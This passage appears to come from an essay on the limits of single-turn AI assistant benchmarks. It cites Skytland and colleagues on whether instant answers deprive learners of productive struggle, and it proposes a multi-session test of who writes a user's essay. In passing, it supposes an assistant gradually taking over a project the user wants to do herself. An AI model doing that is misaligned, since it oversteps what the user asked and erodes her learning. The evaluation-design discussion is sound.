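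These scores measure what models write, so a model can do well without improving anyone's life. Each test also consists of one question and one reply, so it can't show whether an assistant gradually takes over a project. Skytland and colleagues ask whether immediate answers might deprive people of a struggle that would deepen their understanding, but they say their benchmark wasn't designed to answer this. A test designed to find out could begin with a user who says she wants to write her own essay, follow her and the model through several sessions, and score the record of who wrote what.
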